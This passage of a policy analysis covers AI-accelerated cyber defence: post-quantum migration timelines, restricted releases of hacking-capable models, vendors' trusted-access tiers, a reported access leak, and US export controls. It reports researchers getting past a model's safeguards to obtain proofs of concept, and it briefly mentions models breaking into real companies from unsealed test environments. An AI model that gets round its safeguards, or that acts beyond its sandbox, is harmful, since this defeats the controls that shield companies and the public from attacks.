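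Even with all this, a technician still has to travel to a pumping station. The next table splits the insurer's eight-year migration into stages, using invented durations and assuming that AI makes the software work ten times faster.

| Stage | What limits it | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding where the old encryption is | Reading code and records | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rewriting the software | Programmers' time | 2 | 0.2 |
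| Certification | Official examiners and rules | 1 | 1 |
| Buying new equipment | Contracts, budgets and deliveries | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing and installing it | Safe times to stop the service | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 8 | 5.3 |

Speeding up three years of work tenfold saves 2.7 years, cutting the total from 8 years to 5.3. If AI also lets attackers succeed in year 4 instead of year 9, Mosca's shortfall grows from 9 years to 10 + 5.3 − 4 = 11.3. Halving the other stages as well would cut the total to 2.8 years and the shortfall to 8.8, close to the original 9. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why having the same models as attackers isn't enough for defenders to keep pace. Defenders also have to speed up their slowest stages, which depend on budgets, regulators and maintenance schedules.

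Those stages can be shortened. Governments took websites offline within hours when the PHP flaw became public, and a regulator that can take a year over a certificate can usually issue one faster in an emergency. The historical figure of 10 to 20 years comes from periods when few people felt rushed, so a frightened world may need less time. But an emergency programme would cost more and break more things, and factories can't produce a decade's worth of controllers in a year.

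### The cost of starting too early

Moving early also carries risks, especially in cryptography, where a new method has had fewer years of attack. In July 2022, NIST advanced a candidate called SIKE to a further round of study. Weeks later, two researchers in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had relied on SIKE alone to guard against a future threat would have been vulnerable immediately. Google and Cloudflare had tested it on real web traffic in 2019, but only alongside an elliptic curve method, so the break by itself exposed none of that traffic.

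AI now finds such weaknesses sooner, which makes early candidates riskier to adopt but also helps eliminate the bad ones. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team also used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK, the candidate signature scheme that Mythos weakened, by a different mathematical route. NIST's slow selection process adds frustrating lead time, but it kept SIKE and HAWK out of the standards.

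The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems other than national security ones to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Staff working on the move also have less time to install patches, and most break-ins still begin with stolen passwords, phishing or unpatched software. This is a good reason for the NCSC's milder advice to ordinary organisations. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM also warned, in remarks reported by ITPro, that premature changes could do more harm than good.

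As a rough rule, if starting now costs a company an extra £2 million, and a successful attack before a later migration ended would cost it £40 million, starting now is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack is above 2/40, or 5%. The cost of starting now should include the risk of having to migrate twice, and the cost of an attack should include the harm to customers. Water companies and hospitals tend to leave out the harm to customers because much of it falls on other people.

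The early stages are cheap and seldom wasted. A company that knows which systems it owns can install ordinary patches more easily, even if RSA is never broken. Adding a requirement to next year's contract costs little compared with replacing a circuit board later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power for algorithms that don't exist yet.

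NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls this ability to change algorithms without interrupting a service *crypto agility*. It makes choosing the wrong algorithm less damaging, because the second migration is then much shorter than the first. But an attacker may be able to trick a device that accepts both an old and a new algorithm into using the old one, so somebody still has to switch the old one off later.

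## What have labs and governments done with the warning?

Delaying attackers can help defenders even if defenders can't work faster. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company restricted Mythos Preview in April to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached malicious users.

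The delay helps defenders more the faster they can release or install fixes. Suppose attackers need six months to get a model as good as the restricted one. A browser maker that ships fixes every week can use nearly all of that time. A hospital that takes three months to install updates benefits only from fixes released in the first three months. A refinery that stops for maintenance once every four years has a one-in-eight chance of stopping during those six months.

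### Who received Mythos, and on what terms

Project Glasswing's 12 launch organisations, including Anthropic, were all large companies except the non-profit Linux Foundation. They and the 40 or more others that got access on 7 April had to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source foundations.

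On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

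Anthropic said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the roughly 200 participants were about 0.1% of it.

In August the company reached more defenders by letting customers of its code-scanning product use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to search their own code without direct access to the model. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. Anthropic reasons that a criminal can try to steer a model through conversation but can do much less with a tool that only returns patches. The company also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

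Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for direct access at three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
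| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized level. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for that level, and Anthropic thinks most operators need only Defense Access. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse.

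Individuals have to show a photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Fake video threatens this kind of remote check, so a programme meant to keep hacking tools from criminals depends partly on a security assumption weakened by AI. The damage from one successful impostor would be limited, since individuals can get only Defense Access.

### How OpenAI's programmes differ

OpenAI at first gave fewer organisations a special status, but it verified many more people. In April it expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Later that month it released GPT-5.5 for anyone to use, but the model refused some requests unless the user was verified.

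OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels with a published flaw in a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit and offers something safer, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 provides the exploit and a test server to try it on, but refuses to run it against a live site. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber does that. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

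OpenAI's method relies on users being unable to talk the model out of its refusals. Anthropic's April approach did not, because outsiders had no access to Mythos. But OpenAI's method reached more defenders sooner, and by October the two companies' programmes had become much alike. OpenAI's current service, Daybreak, has a Blue level for ordinary defensive work and a Red level for more sensitive work.

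On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support, starting in the United States. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces were already using the service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the commitment is credit for OpenAI's own products, so it costs the company less than $1 billion in cash.

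### Did defenders get there first?

Some did. Mozilla, for one, repaired the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found before outsiders had a comparable model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds some European examples. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. Poland's computer emergency team found six flaws in MikroTik's router operating system. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. In a separate review of 27 software projects by ENISA and the EU's emergency team, maintainers had assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as real. That rate is far higher than curl's maintainers saw, probably because skilled people checked the findings first.

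OpenAI chose these cases, so they show what capable agencies can do with the models but are weak evidence about typical users. OpenAI also reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, but that figure doesn't show how much safer NATO's networks are.

The head start was shorter against rival companies than against criminals, since OpenAI caught up within months but no open-weight model clearly had by December. Anthropic treats its rivals' progress as the reason to hurry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, likewise describes a limited "defender's window" before strong hacking abilities become widely available. So restriction gave defenders at least eight months against criminals who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much time it gave them against a government agency that might steal a model or trick its safeguards.

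### The reported leak

Restricted access may have failed on its first day. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was online from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. It had reportedly learned about those practices from data that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup.

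The group reportedly didn't attack anyone. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's systems. But the group still had access two weeks after the announcement, which suggests Anthropic hadn't noticed.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. That is a guess, but defenders can reasonably plan for it.

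The October rules address some of the weaknesses in this case. Applicants for the two higher levels must confirm that they run background checks, use only devices they control and replace access keys at least every seven days. The limits of 75 and 25 users also reduce the number of people who could leak. But the problem in April was with Anthropic's own contractors, and rules for customers don't cover them.

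### Who was left out

Singh worried that Glasswing would help the largest firms at the expense of their rivals, and wanted officials to check that partners used the model only to make their systems more secure, not to improve their products. Companies can now apply without an invitation, which answers part of this complaint. But the evidence that Anthropic requires still favours established firms. The requirements are a sensible way to keep out criminals' shell companies, but they also exclude honest new businesses. A company's own testing team can qualify for Red Team Access with, for example, a security certificate or a paid bug-reporting scheme that has run for a year, plus proof of its testers' skill. A testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

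Small hospitals and water companies can apply for Defense Access and might hear back in two days, but many have nobody to use it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) says such organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's plan for them relies partly on outside security providers that would run the tools for many clients. That could work well for a town with one IT employee, but it also gives attackers a more valuable target, because a break-in at the provider can lead into every client's network.

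OpenAI has responded to this problem with hands-on help. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in credits, and their staff tested fixes without interrupting the water supply. The September programme adds a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of public bodies about threats and helps them respond. OpenAI has not said how many will take part at first. MS-ISAC lost its federal funding in 2025 and began charging members.

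The billion dollars in credits is also small for the number of organizations it has to cover. If the United States' 50,000 or so community water systems received all of it, each would get $20,000, roughly what Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD. But they have to share it with power companies, local governments and several other groups. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within about six months, by March 2027, near the start of the period in which Britain's NCSC expects open models to match Astra.

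### The American order on early access

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing or permission requirement for new models.

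The order also gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches. If it works, volunteers should get one confirmed report of each flaw instead of duplicates from several companies. CISA had the same 30 days to make it easier for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

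The order provided no new money. It told officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and all of its measures depend on available funds. CyberScoop called the order scaled back. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, so outsiders cannot tell which companies use it or what the tests find.

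### Nineteen days without two models

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public, with blocks on cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. On 12 June, a letter to the company barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice.

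The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

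The order's legality is doubtful. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it lacks that power now. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that the department targeted the models themselves, without specifying any controlled item they might help someone make. A company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

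Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the decision, in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's findings said the company's method made Fable write proofs of concept, which defenders use to understand flaws and check fixes. Stamos said other companies' models could do the same. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen a copy of the findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work and that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

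The government also had a case. A proof of concept gives an attacker a start, and if one company's researchers could get around the safeguards, others could too. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports the concern about foreign intelligence services. But the remedy was badly matched to the danger, because the letter cut off access to the models for people fixing software in allied countries and for Americans it wasn't meant to affect, while comparable models stayed on sale.

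On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and by 1 July it had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Mythos 5 went to American organisations. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group. The order of 2 June may not create a licensing system, but developers that have seen a rival lose two products overnight have good reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

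Woodward and Rogoyski take the episode as proof that the United States can withdraw its allies' cyber defences within days. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Even if these were several months behind the frontier, they would still be useful for routine work, such as searching a council's website for common mistakes.

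### The September accord, the banks and Britain

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might have caught the unsealed test environments that let models break into real companies that summer. The accord does not help organizations such as hospitals secure their old servers.

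Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, has warned about the cyber risks of frontier models (Nusca, 2026, *What’s inside Anthropic Claude Fable, Mythos 5.1*). His warning doesn't oblige banks to act, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to test their systems since January 2025. The most important banks must also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. A bank that completed its exercise in March 2026, a month before Mythos, may not need another until 2029.

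Britain has mostly tested models and given advice, through AISI's evaluations and the ministers' letter to business leaders in April. The NCSC reported in March that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, and that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. Figures like these help a security manager argue for a larger budget, but the board doesn't have to approve it.

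### What nobody has to do

The table sets the main kinds of preparation against the money and duties that apply to them.

| Protective work | Money or duty in place | Largely uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in widely used software | AI companies' credits and software makers' own budgets | Software that only a few organisations run |
| Checking reports and fixing open-source code | Anthropic's $4 million in donations, and credits for AI tools | Paid time for most volunteers |
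| Installing fixes at small hospitals and utilities | OpenAI's credits and training, and CISA's help if funds allow | Extra staff, test equipment and planned stoppages |
| Replacing equipment that nobody can patch | Owners' ordinary budgets | Most of the cost |
| Moving to post-quantum encryption | Deadlines for US federal agencies, if funds allow | Many private companies and local services |
| Replacing checks that rely on a voice or document | NIST's rules for logins to US government systems | Payroll offices, help desks and many banks |

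Money has gone mainly to work that models do well. Anthropic has offered as much as $135 million in credits for its own models and $4 million in donations, so credits make up about 97% of its support. Credits can help a volunteer write a patch but can't pay that volunteer to spend a month reviewing patches, although Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. In the invented example of an insurer's eight-year migration, credits would apply to the three years of finding and rewriting software, but not to the five years of certification, buying and installation.

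Security obligations are weakest in the sectors that are slowest to fix. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The associations argued that small utilities could not afford the inspections. They were probably right, but utilities in that position can't afford to replace their pump controllers either.
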